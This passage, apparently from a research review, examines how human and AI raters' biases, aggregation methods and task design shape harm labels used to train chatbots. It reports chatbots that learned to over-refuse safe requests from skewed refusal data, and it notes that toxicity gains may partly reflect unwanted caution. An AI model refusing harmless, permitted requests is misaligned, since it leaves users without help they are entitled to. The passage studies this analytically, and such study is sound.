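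The training set had 2,679 requests to refuse and 2,679 to answer. If every request to refuse came with one high-scoring refusal, and a third of the requests to answer came with one low-scoring refusal, the reward model was trained on 2,679 high-scoring refusals and 893 low-scoring ones. That fits the three-to-one imbalance that the researchers report. After training, the reward model scored refusals of safe requests almost as high as helpful answers, although safety data made up only 1% of its training data.

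To fix the imbalance, the researchers replaced one of the weaker replies to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50. They trained again, and the new chatbot no longer refused everything, but in a test with human judges it still refused about 15% of safe requests, compared with 2% for a chatbot trained only on helpfulness data.

This is better evidence of cause than a comparison between two groups of raters, because the researchers changed the data and saw the behavior change. It also shows a risk that agreement statistics can't detect. Ten raters could agree on every score in the dataset and still leave out the replies that were most needed to train the reward model.

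The episode is weaker evidence about the effects of raters' personal histories, because ambiguous instructions caused the gap and nothing suggests that trauma or group membership did. But personal history could produce a similar gap if, for example, people who had been stalked avoided collecting harmless replies about former partners.

Labels can also become wrong when the policy changes, even if no rater made a mistake. Mu and colleagues trained another chatbot on safety data from before a policy change, and it too refused more than it should have, though the raters may have followed the old instructions perfectly.

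### Chatbots tuned on different groups' ratings

Ali and colleagues asked whether it matters whose ratings train a chatbot. Between September 2024 and January 2025 they recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person read five replies to prompts about gender and rated each one on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This gave 27,375 ratings, of which 5,475 were for toxicity.

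The prompts came from earlier collections, including Anthropic's red-teaming data. An open model without safety filtering wrote the replies, and it was sometimes instructed to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy. About three people rated each of the 1,761 replies. On a typical question, only 15% of the replies got identical ratings from everyone who rated them.

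Men found the replies less toxic than women did, with an odds ratio of 0.82. If 30% of women called a reply toxic, about 26% of men would. Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 1.27 times those of liberals, and Black participants' odds were 1.44 times those of White participants.

The researchers then tuned seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. DPO gives each reply a score based on how much more likely the tuned chatbot is to produce it than the original was:

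score = ln(probability from the tuned chatbot / probability from the original chatbot)

It puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the chatbot so that the reply with the better rating is more likely to win. An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the tuned chatbots' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked each answer as emotionally aware or not.

| First group's ratings | Second group's ratings | What the AI judge scored | First minus second |
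|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals | Conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants | Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

These results are consistent with lenient ratings producing chatbots that do worse on the quality being rated. Men rated the replies as less toxic than women did, and the chatbots tuned on men's ratings were more toxic. Black and conservative participants rated the replies higher for emotional awareness, and the chatbots tuned on their ratings showed less of it. The group differences in one quality did not carry over to the other. For example, chatbots tuned on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness.

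However, leniency alone may not explain the results. Participants rated five replies drawn at random, so most training pairs probably compared ratings from two different people. Within the women's data, strictness shared by all women would raise both ratings in a pair, and the same reply would still win. The gap between the chatbots would then have to come from women and men ranking the replies differently, from more noise in one group's data, or from chance.

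Chance is harder to rule out than the published p-value of 0.002 for the gap between women and men suggests. Pooling seven models makes it less likely that a quirk of one model produced the gap. But all seven learned from the same women and men, so if the women in this sample happened to get nastier replies or be unusually strict, that would affect every model. The comparison by ethnicity is the most vulnerable to chance, because only 138 participants were Black, and they could supply at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

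The researchers could estimate the role of chance by splitting the women at random into two halves and tuning the seven models on each half. If the two sets of chatbots often differed by 0.03 in toxicity, a gap of 0.035 between women's and men's chatbots could easily be due to chance.

Even if the 0.035 gap is real, it is small. Tuning on everyone's ratings cut toxicity by 0.242, about seven times as much. The gap also comes from replacing one group entirely with the other. If the effect is proportional to the share of women, raising that share from 50% to 60% would lower toxicity by 0.0035.

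The AI judge makes such small differences harder to interpret. Two human experts checked its scores on 50 answers and agreed with it 85% of the time, give or take about 10 percentage points. Errors that affect all chatbots equally would cancel in a comparison. But if GPT-4o-mini scores toxicity more like the women than the men, that similarity would give the women's chatbots better scores. A mixed panel of men and women scoring the same answers, without knowing which chatbot wrote them, would be a better test.

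### Five ways of handling disagreement

The largest differences in the study by Ali and colleagues came from how they combined ratings. They built five versions of the toxicity data and tuned the seven models on each. The label counts below are calculated from the published totals. DPO learns from pairs of replies, so the number of training examples may have differed from these counts.

| Method | Labels left | Change in toxicity |
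|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One person's rating per reply | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only replies with full agreement | About 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains meaningful information and that removing it weakens safety training. The poor result from requiring full agreement only weakly supports this, because that method discarded about 85% of the replies. A chatbot tuned on 260 randomly chosen labels might have done just as badly.

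The five-point scale may explain why averaging beat majority vote. The amount of data explains it less easily, since both methods leave one label per reply. Suppose three people rate a reply 1, 4 and 5. The average rounds to 3, which uses all three opinions. No rating has a majority, so majority vote picks one at random. With about three raters per reply, this must have happened often, and it would make majority vote behave much like choosing one person's rating. The results for those two methods, −0.158 and −0.146, are close. They are weak evidence about majority vote on yes/no questions, where three raters always produce a majority.

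The result for averaging is also a problem for the claim about disagreement. Averaging hides disagreement as thoroughly as a vote does, since an average of 3 can mean that everyone chose 3 or that half chose 1 and half chose 5. Yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating, and the difference was not significant. Using everyone's opinion seems to have helped by reducing noise, which would work even if the disagreement had no meaning.

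A fairer test would give each method the same replies and the same number of training pairs. The researchers could also shuffle each reply's ratings among raters of similar strictness. If a chatbot tuned on the shuffled data did as well as one tuned on the original data, the original chatbot's performance could not have come from what particular raters noticed.

Reducing the number of points on the scale had a smaller effect. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. All participants had used the five-point scale, and the researchers merged the answers afterward. For the two-point version they also dropped neutral answers, which again left less data. The experiment shows the effect of discarding detail, but not how people would have answered a yes/no question.

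The training algorithm mattered more than either the scale or the group of raters. When the researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO cut toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimization, which generates several answers and makes the better-scoring ones more likely, cut it by 0.020 with the same amount of data.

Lower toxicity counts as an improvement in all these figures, so the chatbot that refused every safe request would have scored very well. Ali and colleagues tested general knowledge after tuning and found mixed, mostly small changes, but a knowledge test would not show whether a chatbot had become reluctant to answer harmless questions about gender. Without a count of such refusals, some of the drop of 0.242 could be due to unwanted caution.

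### From Ruth's history to a chatbot's answer

Ruth's experience of stalking can affect a chatbot only if it changes her ratings, her ratings change the training signal, and the signal changes how the chatbot answers. The evidence is strongest for the last step. When Mu and colleagues corrected their data, the chatbot no longer refused everything, and in the experiments by Ali and colleagues, treating the same ratings differently produced chatbots with different levels of toxicity.

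Suppose 95 people each compare response B, the advice to send one friendly reply, with a curt refusal, and 57 of them prefer response B. Ruth supplies another five comparisons and chooses the refusal each time. The best-fitting gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses is then 0.28 in favor of response B. If five people who split the same way as the other 95 had taken her place, the gap would be 0.41. Ruth supplied 5% of the data and reduced response B's lead by about 30%, but this calculation doesn't show whether a chatbot trained on these scores would give different advice.

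Evidence for the start of the chain comes from the surveys, clinical studies and experiments on item order. Most of these did not involve chatbot ratings, and none trained a chatbot. Kern and colleagues traced the effect of screen design as far as a classifier, as Suvarna and colleagues did for raters' membership of a targeted group. Ali and colleagues traced the effects of raters' gender, politics and ethnicity all the way to a chatbot's answers, but these effects were small and might be due to chance. The effects of harassment, trauma, anxiety, long exposure and item order on chatbots are still inferred from separate pieces of evidence.

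An experiment on stalking could test whether raters' histories affect chatbots trained on their ratings. Researchers would ask about people's histories before the task, then have 200 people who had been stalked and 200 who had not rate the same replies about former partners. They would tune several copies of a chatbot on each group's ratings, and on random halves of each group to measure the effect of chance. Overall toxicity would be the wrong outcome to measure, because averaging could hide an effect limited to one topic. The test should instead use new questions about unwanted contact, with people who support stalking victims judging the advice. It should also include harmless questions, such as how to return a former partner's belongings, to check whether ratings from people who had been stalked taught the chatbot to recognize danger or only to refuse.

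## Tests of AI models used as harm raters

An AI model has no history of harassment and does not get tired. A developer can also show it one item at a time, so an earlier item about a nerve agent can't influence its rating of the relationship advice. AI feedback could therefore remove several of the influences on Ruth's rating, but the model's own biases affect every label it produces.

### How an AI judge produces labels

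In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues began with an assistant that answered harmful requests. They had it criticize each answer against a written principle and then rewrite the answer. After several rounds with randomly drawn principles, they trained the assistant on the final versions. The trained assistant then wrote pairs of responses, and an AI model compared each pair under a principle to produce the harmlessness labels.

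Human judgment still enters this process in three places. The first is the principles, which people write. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way and that a wider group should redo the work. The choice matters for response B, the advice to send a former partner one friendly reply. The message is legal, so a principle against helping with illegal acts gives a judge no reason to reject the response, but a principle about the user's safety might.

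People also shape the judge through its training data. Bai and colleagues used human ratings of helpfulness to build their assistant, and the underlying language model had learned from text that people wrote. The judge may therefore lack information about stalking that those sources leave out.

People supply the labels used to check whether a judge is accurate. The researchers wrote 438 pairs of responses, ranked the two responses in each pair, and tested their models on them. Such a test won't reveal a blind spot that the judge shares with the people who wrote it. Crowdworkers then compared the finished chatbots, with instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses.

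Written principles make a policy easier to change, because a developer can edit a sentence and have the AI judge relabel everything. Human labels are harder to update, and training on outdated ones made an OpenAI chatbot refuse too many requests.

### Agreement with the average rater

Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, had five AI models rate the 350 DICES conversations and compared the ratings with the share of 112 human raters who had called each conversation unsafe. GPT-4's safe/unsafe ratings correlated at 0.59 with that share, compared with 0.51 for the median human rater and 0.72 for the average of three random raters. The standard formula for averaging raters correctly predicts the 0.72 from the 0.51, and by the same formula GPT-4 did about as well as the average of one and a half human raters.

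GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most human raters found unsafe. In 17 of them, the chatbot had given bland advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter, such as recommending honest communication in a relationship. Response B is advice of this kind. GPT-4 also flagged 21 conversations that most human raters found safe, usually because the chatbot had expressed a stereotype or failed to object to a hateful remark. Noise in the human ratings can't explain these differences, because the averages of two random halves of the raters had a correlation of 0.95. The differences might come from the rating instructions, which were not the same for GPT-4 and the human raters.

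Newer AI judges with detailed instructions do better on some tests. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two AI judges scored final responses against twenty written principles. Their scores correlated with human scores at 0.82 on average, compared with 0.78 among the human raters themselves. The comparison used only 80 examples, so the judges' lead could be due to chance, but the sample gives little reason to think they were worse than another human rater.

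### Agreement with different groups

Movva and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 agreed more with some groups than others. They found no significant difference among ten groups defined by race and gender, but the groups were too small to rule out a meaningful one. Agreement with GPT-4 often varied as much among individuals within a group as it did across the whole pool. When the researchers asked GPT-4 which of two racial groups had found a conversation more unsafe, its answers were unrelated to the real differences.

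A model can match the overall ratings of a pool of raters without matching those of the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first group and 20% of the second choose answer A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still matches the overall 50% exactly.

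Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, tested newer models on DICES with a stricter method. They drew a panel of human labels for each conversation, replaced one label with the AI model's, and measured how much agreement (alpha) fell. By default, a model passes if they can be confident that disagreement (1 minus alpha) rises by less than 10%. Human raters' alpha on DICES is only 0.20, so when a model replaces one label in three, alpha must stay above 0.12 for the model to pass. A model that answered at random would lower alpha to about 0.07 and fail.

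With the full pool of raters, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two Google models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B) passed. The researchers then repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model, passed in every group. The other three failed among Latino raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna also failed in two other groups.

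These failures are weak evidence of bias against a group. All of them were narrow, and a model that takes 13 tests has many chances to fail one narrowly. The three failures among Latino raters are also based on the same 22 people. Those raters agreed with one another more than any other group did, which made their tests slightly harder to pass. The researchers' simulations give a stronger reason to test groups separately. When one group dominated the pool, a simulated model that rated like the smaller group rarely passed, even if its ratings were less noisy than the human ones.

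*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compares four small open models with human raters from many countries and reports a more regular pattern. The study profiled each model by its behavior on items where its label matched none of the human ones, then measured which raters had the most similar profiles. With profiles from three of the four datasets, every model was closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. Lai and colleagues suspect that the text used to train language models underrepresents African views of what is offensive.

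The gaps are small, however. About 29% of the women from Oceania and 22% of the African men were in the quarter of raters nearest to the model, compared with the 25% expected if group made no difference. With 169 African men, 22% is only about one standard error below 25%. The results for the four models are also not independent, because the researchers compared all of them with the same raters. When the profiles came from the same dataset as the raters, the pattern changed from model to model, and one model was closer than average to the African men.

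### Question order, batches and other design choices

Task design also affects the labels AI judges give. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) reused the 3,000 tweets from the human experiment on screen design. Seven AI models labeled each tweet for offensive language and hate speech three times under each of 12 designs, producing 755,999 labels per question. The designs differed in the order of the questions, whether a model answered them together or separately, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence.

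Repeated runs of the same design agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91. When the design changed, the same model's labels agreed less, with a median kappa of 0.76. Agreement with the human majority was lower still, at 0.54. A developer who only reruns the same prompt would therefore overestimate how stable the labels are.

Question order affects both human and AI labels, but in different ways. The table shows how much more often people or models used a label when its question came first instead of second.

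| Raters and design | "Hate speech" | "Offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| People, two screens per tweet | +1.4 points | −0.3 points |
| People, two passes through the batch | +1.7 points | +4.6 points |
| AI models, both questions in one prompt | −3.0 points | +1.6 points |

People chose the label "hate speech" slightly more often when the hate speech question came first, while the AI models on average chose it less often. The models differed widely, however. Putting the hate speech question first lowered Mistral Large 3's rate by about 11 points and raised Mistral Medium 3.5's by about 5. The comparison between people and models is imperfect because people answered on separate screens and the models gave both answers in one reply.

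Asking both questions together, with the offensive language question first, also affected people and models in opposite ways. It lowered people's use of "offensive" by 6.0 points and raised the models' by 2.7. A pilot with human raters therefore doesn't reliably predict how a prompt will affect an AI judge.

Batching undermines the claim that an AI model judges each item afresh. Showing a model six tweets at once cut costs by about 76%, so developers have a reason to do it. It also lowered the average rate of "offensive" labels by 5.9 points, although much of that came from a 20-point drop in Llama 3.1 8B, the least consistent model. For hate speech, batching raised the rate in three models and lowered it in four. The batches stayed the same throughout, so the study can't show whether a vicious tweet makes the others in its batch look milder to a model, as it might to a person.

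Across the six designs without a confidence question, the AI models' label rates had a standard deviation of 4.6 points for offensive language and 5.1 for hate speech. For people, the figures were 3.3 and 2.7 across five designs. This suggests that design affects AI models' labels too, but it doesn't prove that models are more sensitive to design than people are, because the two sets of designs differ. For hate speech, the choice of model mattered even more: GPT-5.4 marked 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini marked 39.8%.

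Constitutional AI uses pairwise comparison, in which a model judge chooses between two responses. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that a judge's choice can depend on which response comes first, and that judges favor text they wrote themselves. A developer can correct for position by asking twice with the responses swapped, but this doesn't correct for a judge's preference for its own writing.

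### Comments that say "you"

The clearest example of a bias that AI judges have and human raters mostly lack comes from online arguments. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments that human raters had already judged. They then counted words such as "you" and "your" in the comments that most human raters had called non-toxic.

| Non-toxic comments | Flagged by one human rater | Flagged by Claude Haiku |
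|---|---|---|
| No second-person words | 5.9% | 12.1% |
| Four or more | 10.0% | 50.9% |

Haiku flagged a comment that recommended "you also read this awesome article" and passed the same comment with "they" in place of "you".

Replies deeper in a thread contain "you" more often, so this bias also distorts conclusions about conversations. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of replies according to the human labels, but rises by 0.93 according to Haiku's. When Yue and Vance replaced "you" with third-person words in a sample of about 60,000 comments, two thirds of the false rise disappeared, so the word itself causes much of it. Showing Haiku the comment being replied to made the false rise larger.

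The evidence is against the alternative explanation that Haiku was noticing real hostility the raters missed, as an in-group rater might. Even among comments that no rater had marked as toxic, insulting or otherwise abusive, Haiku flagged 8.3% of those with no second-person words and 42.9% of those with four or more. Raters who saw the earlier comment, and so knew whom the reply addressed, also found no rise in toxicity with depth.

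All seven models in the study flagged comments containing "you" too often, but overall agreement with human labels did not reveal the resulting distortion. When Haiku scored comments from 0 to 100 and flagged as many as the raters had, it agreed with them better than Gemma 3 27B did (kappa 0.31 against 0.26). Yet Haiku's labels wrongly showed toxicity rising with depth, while Gemma's correctly showed it falling.

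Haiku did not have this bias in conversations between people and chatbots, which is the most relevant result for harmlessness data. A chatbot normally addresses its user as "you", so the word may be less of a sign of conflict there. The study shows that an AI judge can make this kind of error, but it does not show that the error affects chatbot training.

### Rare harms and a sequential-learning model

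People tend to widen a concept such as "unethical" when clear cases become rare. Albrecht and Spektor tested whether a model that learns from sequences would do the same. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a kind of neural network that keeps some memory of earlier inputs and is older and much simpler than a chatbot. It learned from 1,000 examples to sort numbers into a low and a high category. The two categories were equally common in the first half of the examples, but only about 10% of the second half were high.

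On a test in which high numbers were rare, the network recognized every low number but only 61% of the high ones. Its concept of "high" had narrowed, because when most cases are low, "low" is more likely to be the right guess for a doubtful case. A harm classifier repeatedly retrained on mostly safe responses could start to miss rare harms in the same way.

An AI judge that rates one item at a time doesn't learn between ratings, so neither kind of drift should occur unless the developer retrains it or puts many items in one prompt. Albrecht and Spektor caution that more complex networks might behave differently, and the LSTM is weak evidence of how a language model would rate items in a long batch.

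### Repeatability and shared bias

The case for AI raters is strongest for errors that arise as people rate many items in a row. A model that rates each tweet separately can't show the 2.8-point decline that Beck and colleagues found over 50 tweets, and it can rate the same item again without remembering it. When Yue and Vance had Haiku relabel a sample, only 2.4% of its flags changed.

The same repeatability makes an AI judge's biases hard to average out. Of 100 non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words, one human rater would wrongly flag about 10, and a majority vote of three raters would wrongly flag about 3 if their mistakes were independent. Haiku would wrongly flag about 51, and asking it three times would barely change that number.

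Using several different AI judges helps with some errors. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges agreed poorly on safety and cultural sensitivity, and it concludes that they have no common definition of safety. Combining a strict judge with a lenient one can therefore produce a more moderate threshold. But judges can share errors. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges rated how well an answer did its task, and their agreement with people was 88% of the level people reached with one another. It was only 58% and 66% of that level on two more subjective scales, although the judges agreed with one another more than with people. A panel of the seven models that Yue and Vance tested would still flag too many comments containing "you".

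A judge's stated confidence doesn't identify these errors reliably. Reiter and colleagues found that it was a much better predictor of whether the model would repeat its label than of whether a person would agree with that label.

AI judges do make it easier to test for a bias that the developer already suspects. The developer can easily change a single word in thousands of items and have the judge rate them again, whereas a veteran who rates four versions of a weapons question may remember the earlier ones. To find a bias that nobody suspects, the developer still needs human labels to compare with the judge's. In simulations by Yue and Vance, 1,000 well-chosen human labels were enough to reject Haiku's false rise. But the comparison can miss mistakes that the human raters also make. If none of them knows how stalkers behave, a judge that passes response B will appear to be right.

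## What the mathematics of aggregation can correct

Combining ratings can correct individual raters' mistakes, but only when those mistakes differ. If nobody in a pool of raters knows how stalkers behave, a bigger panel from that pool will still rate response B, the friendly reply to a former partner, as low in harm, and with more confidence.

### What an average removes

In short form, the rating equation is

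rating = H + S + e

H is the harm of the item, S is the sum of the rater's shifts on it, and e is noise. The shifts differ between raters, but they have a mean across the whole pool, which we can call b. When a developer averages the ratings of n randomly chosen raters, the noise and the differences between raters partly cancel. The mean shift does not:

typical error of the average = √(b² + σ²/n)

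Here σ is the standard deviation of individual ratings around the pool's mean. Suppose σ is 20 points and the pool rates an item 5 points too high on average.

| Raters | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6 |
| 4 | 11.2 |
| 16 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 |

The first 16 raters remove about two thirds of the error, and the last 900 remove 0.4 points. Splitting the 1,000 raters into random halves wouldn't reveal the remaining 5 points of error, because both halves share them and their averages would typically differ by only about one point. The mean shift is unlikely to be zero in practice, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistencies lean in particular directions.

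A pairwise choice removes part of the mean shift before any averaging, because each rater's threshold shift applies to both responses and cancels. Content-specific shifts, such as Ruth's 20 points for response B, remain. If the whole pool shared her history, averaging the differences between scores would not remove any of the 20 points.

### Majority votes in a mixed pool

Voting can magnify a small difference between pools. Suppose people who have been stalked flag response B with probability 0.9, and everyone else flags it with probability 0.3. In a pool where 30% have been stalked, a randomly chosen rater flags it with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48. In a pool where 40% have been stalked, the probability is 0.54.

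| Raters per item | Majority flags it, 30% stalked | Majority flags it, 40% stalked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% |
| 5 | 46% | 57% |
| 101 | 34% | 79% |
| 1,001 | 10% | 99% |

With five raters, the two pools give similar results. With a thousand, one developer almost always labels the response safe and the other almost always labels it harmful, although the pools differ by only a tenth of their members. The label depends on whether stalked raters make up more or less than a third of the pool, because at exactly a third, a random rater flags the item half the time. Adding raters gives a more reliable estimate of what most of this pool thinks, which may not be what the developer wanted to know.

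Recording the share of raters who flag an item avoids the jump, since 48% and 54% are close. But measuring that share takes many raters. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using between 3 and 100 raters' labels per item. About 10 raters per item were enough for most of the possible improvement in predicting how people's answers would divide, but learning which items people disagree about most took 20 to 50.

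### Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy

A majority vote counts careful and careless raters equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They designed the method for patient records, but it also works for harm labels.

The algorithm starts with a provisional answer for each item, usually the majority vote. Treating these answers as correct, it calculates what share of items are harmful, how often each rater flags harmful items, and how often each flags harmless ones. It then uses those rates to calculate the probability that each item is harmful. It recalculates the rates from these probabilities and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

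Suppose the current estimates say that 40% of items are harmful, that one careful rater flags 90% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones, and that two careless raters each flag 60% and 40%. The careful rater flags an item, and the other two pass it. The method multiplies the share of such items by the probability of each rater's label:

if harmful: 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0576

if harmless: 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0216

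The probability that the item is harmful is 0.0576 / (0.0576 + 0.0216), or 73%, so the careful rater overrules the majority.

Estimating each rater's error rates can help a great deal when raters differ in skill. In a simulation from *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), each item received five labels from a pool of twelve simulated workers, two of whom were wrong more often than right. Majority votes recovered 87.3% of the correct labels, while the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates these error rates, recovered 94.4%. When mediocre workers replaced the two bad ones, the method's lead shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

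### Shared mistakes

The careful rater in the example gained influence by agreeing with other raters on other items. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes the method as "a popularity contest for labels", and a rater who knows something the others don't can be outvoted.

Suppose Ruth and four other raters label 100 items. All five flag 40 plainly harmful items and pass 40 harmless ones. The other 20 are harmful because they give friendly-sounding advice to contact a stalker, but only Ruth flags them. The majority vote marks these 20 as harmless. When each rater's error rates are then estimated from the majority labels, the other four look perfect, while Ruth appears to flag 20 of 60 harmless items. Those rates give each of the 20 items a zero probability of being harmful, so further rounds change nothing. Ruth actually made no mistakes, and the other four each missed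 a third of the harmful items.

The method goes wrong because it assumes that raters make their mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. If four people each missed a third of 60 harmful items independently, the probability that all four missed any given item would be 1/81, so we would expect them to have less than one missed item in common. They actually missed the same 20. Under the model, one unreliable rater is a far more likely explanation, and this wrong solution reproduces the observed labels exactly. Adding a second rater with Ruth's knowledge would not reverse the result, because two people raising the same false alarms by chance is more likely than four missing the same items.

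Medical statisticians have studied this problem in diagnostic tests, using the same kind of model. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, simulated a disease that affected 40% of people and three observers who each missed 25% of the people with it and wrongly diagnosed 25% of the people without it. The table shows the model's estimated miss rates as the first two observers' errors became more closely linked.

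| Link between the first two observers' errors | Estimated misses, first two | Estimated misses, third |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| Half the possible maximum | 15% | 32% |
| Maximum | 6% | 36% |

All three observers were equally accurate throughout, but the independent one appeared six times as bad as the other two. Adding a fourth, independent observer reduced the bias.

Statisticians differ on how much linked errors matter. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) concludes that the estimates for three tests have no basis when errors are linked. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found that the bias was generally small when the shared cause had a moderate effect, and that when there was bias, adding a term for linked errors to the model worked well. Torrance-Rynard, in *Effects of dependent errors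 in the assessment of diagnostic test performance*, also found that the bias is often small, but warns that it can be more serious when the disease is rare and the tests raise many false alarms. Strict raters checking an increasingly safe chatbot would face similar conditions, with few harmful replies and many false alarms.

### Near-certain labels for divided panels

Another difficulty, besides linked errors, is that the method assumes every item has one true answer. Kohli applied it to the chatbot conversations in the DICES dataset. The method assigned a single verdict with more than 99% confidence to 92% of the conversations in the larger set and 98% in the smaller one, although raters had disagreed about many of them.

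Treating each vote as separate evidence can turn an almost even split into a near-certain label. Suppose raters flag 55% of harmful items and 20% of harmless ones. A flag then multiplies the odds that an item is harmful by 0.55 / 0.20 = 2.75, and a vote not to flag multiplies them by 0.45 / 0.80 = 0.56. If the odds start out even and 45 of 100 raters flag an item, the final odds that it is harmful are above a million to one.

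In Kohli's results, raters gave the more common verdict on 78% to 83% of the conversations that deserved it according to the model. For the less common verdict, the figure was only 50% to 61%. Kohli interprets this as the model mistaking legitimate disagreement for incompetence. (Kohli calls the common verdict "unsafe", but most ratings in the smaller set were "safe", so the two names may be reversed.)

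The processed labels also lost most of the information about which conversations divided people. With ten raters per conversation in the smaller set, disagreement measured by the simple share of votes correlated at 0.63 with disagreement in the full panel. After Dawid-Skene processing, the correlation was 0.23. As Kohli acknowledges, this comparison treats the full panel's split as the right answer, so it counts against the method for doing what Dawid and Skene designed it to do. A confident label is an improvement on a split one if half of the panel is wrong.

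### Estimating items and raters together

The many-facet Rasch model, the log-odds version of the rating equation, estimates every item's harm and every rater's threshold shift from the same ratings, so it doesn't treat a strict rater as an inaccurate one. Suppose the other terms give log-odds of 0.5 for choosing the higher of two neighboring answers. A rater with a threshold shift of 1 has log-odds of 1.5 and chooses the higher answer 82% of the time. A rater with a shift of −1 has log-odds of −0.5 and chooses it 38% of the time. They often disagree, but both fit the model, and neither has to be wrong.

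The estimates depend on overlap between raters. Suppose Ruth rates item X at 60 and item Y at 40, while Omar rates item Y at 50 and item Z at 70, on a simple point scale without noise. Omar rated item Y 10 points higher than Ruth did, so he is 10 points stricter, and Ruth would have rated item Z at 60. Items X and Z are therefore equally harmful. If Ruth and Omar had no items in common, and no chain of other raters connected them, nobody could tell whether Omar was stricter or had received more harmful items.

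*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* built these links into its data collection, which covered 50,070 comments and 11,143 raters. Each rater judged 20 new comments and 6 from a shared reference set, and four raters judged each new comment. The estimates of raters' thresholds had a reliability of 94%, which means that very little of the variation between them came from estimation error.

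### Racial identity in the hate speech corpus

In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) used this corpus of about 50,000 comments and 10,000 raters to test whether people react more strongly to hatred of their own racial group. They fitted separate models to comments about Black people and comments about White people, then compared each person's two thresholds among the 4,276 raters who had judged both kinds.

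The median Black rater had 1.42 times the odds of choosing a more hateful answer when a comment was about Black people rather than White people, after the model adjusted for the comments' hatefulness. For the median White rater, the ratio was 0.97. At a ratio of 1.42, a Black rater with a 30% chance of choosing the more hateful answer for a comment about White people would have about a 38% chance of choosing it for an equally hateful comment about Black people. Individuals varied widely in both groups.

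The researchers then estimated a separate adjustment for each rater and each kind of comment. More Black than White raters were especially sensitive to comments about Black people, and the reverse was true for comments about White people. But most individual adjustments were not statistically significant, so the model described groups better than it identified particular raters.

The last test used 55,603 ratings and eight racial categories for both raters and targets. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters were significantly more likely to give higher ratings to comments about their own group. Latino raters were not, despite a large sample. Effects were small for most pairings of a rater from one group with a comment about another.

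A single threshold per rater would miss these content-specific shifts. Sachdeva and colleagues call them "sensitivities" because the corpus has no correct answers to measure bias against. They still recommend training White raters to match Black raters' sensitivity to comments about Black people, because White raters lack the relevant experience. That may be good advice, but it rests on the argument that Black raters know more about such comments, since the model shows only that the groups differ.

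### The missing zero point

No model of this kind can find the true level of harm from ratings alone. Add any constant k to the harm (H) of every item and subtract it from every rater's threshold shift (T):

(H + k) + (T − k) = H + T

If a model predicts each rating by adding the rater's shift to the item's harm, then lowering every harm and raising every shift by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. For example, Ruth and Omar's ratings of three items fit harms of 60, 40 and 60 with shifts of 0 and 10 as well as they fit harms of 50, 30 and 50 with shifts of 10 and 20. The ratings show that Omar is 10 points stricter than Ruth, but not whether either of them is too strict. Software fixes the shifts by convention, for example by setting the average rater's shift to zero, which defines the average rater as correct.

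Sachdeva and Boudol encountered this limit when they compared a scale built from AI ratings with one built from human ratings. They had to shift one scale until a question about sentiment had the same position on both, and choosing another question would have changed every other comparison. In a separate analysis, they fixed the comments and questions at the values estimated from human ratings, and found that all nine AI models flagged more readily than the median human rater. This comparison is meaningful, but the result would look the same whether the models were too strict or people were too lenient.

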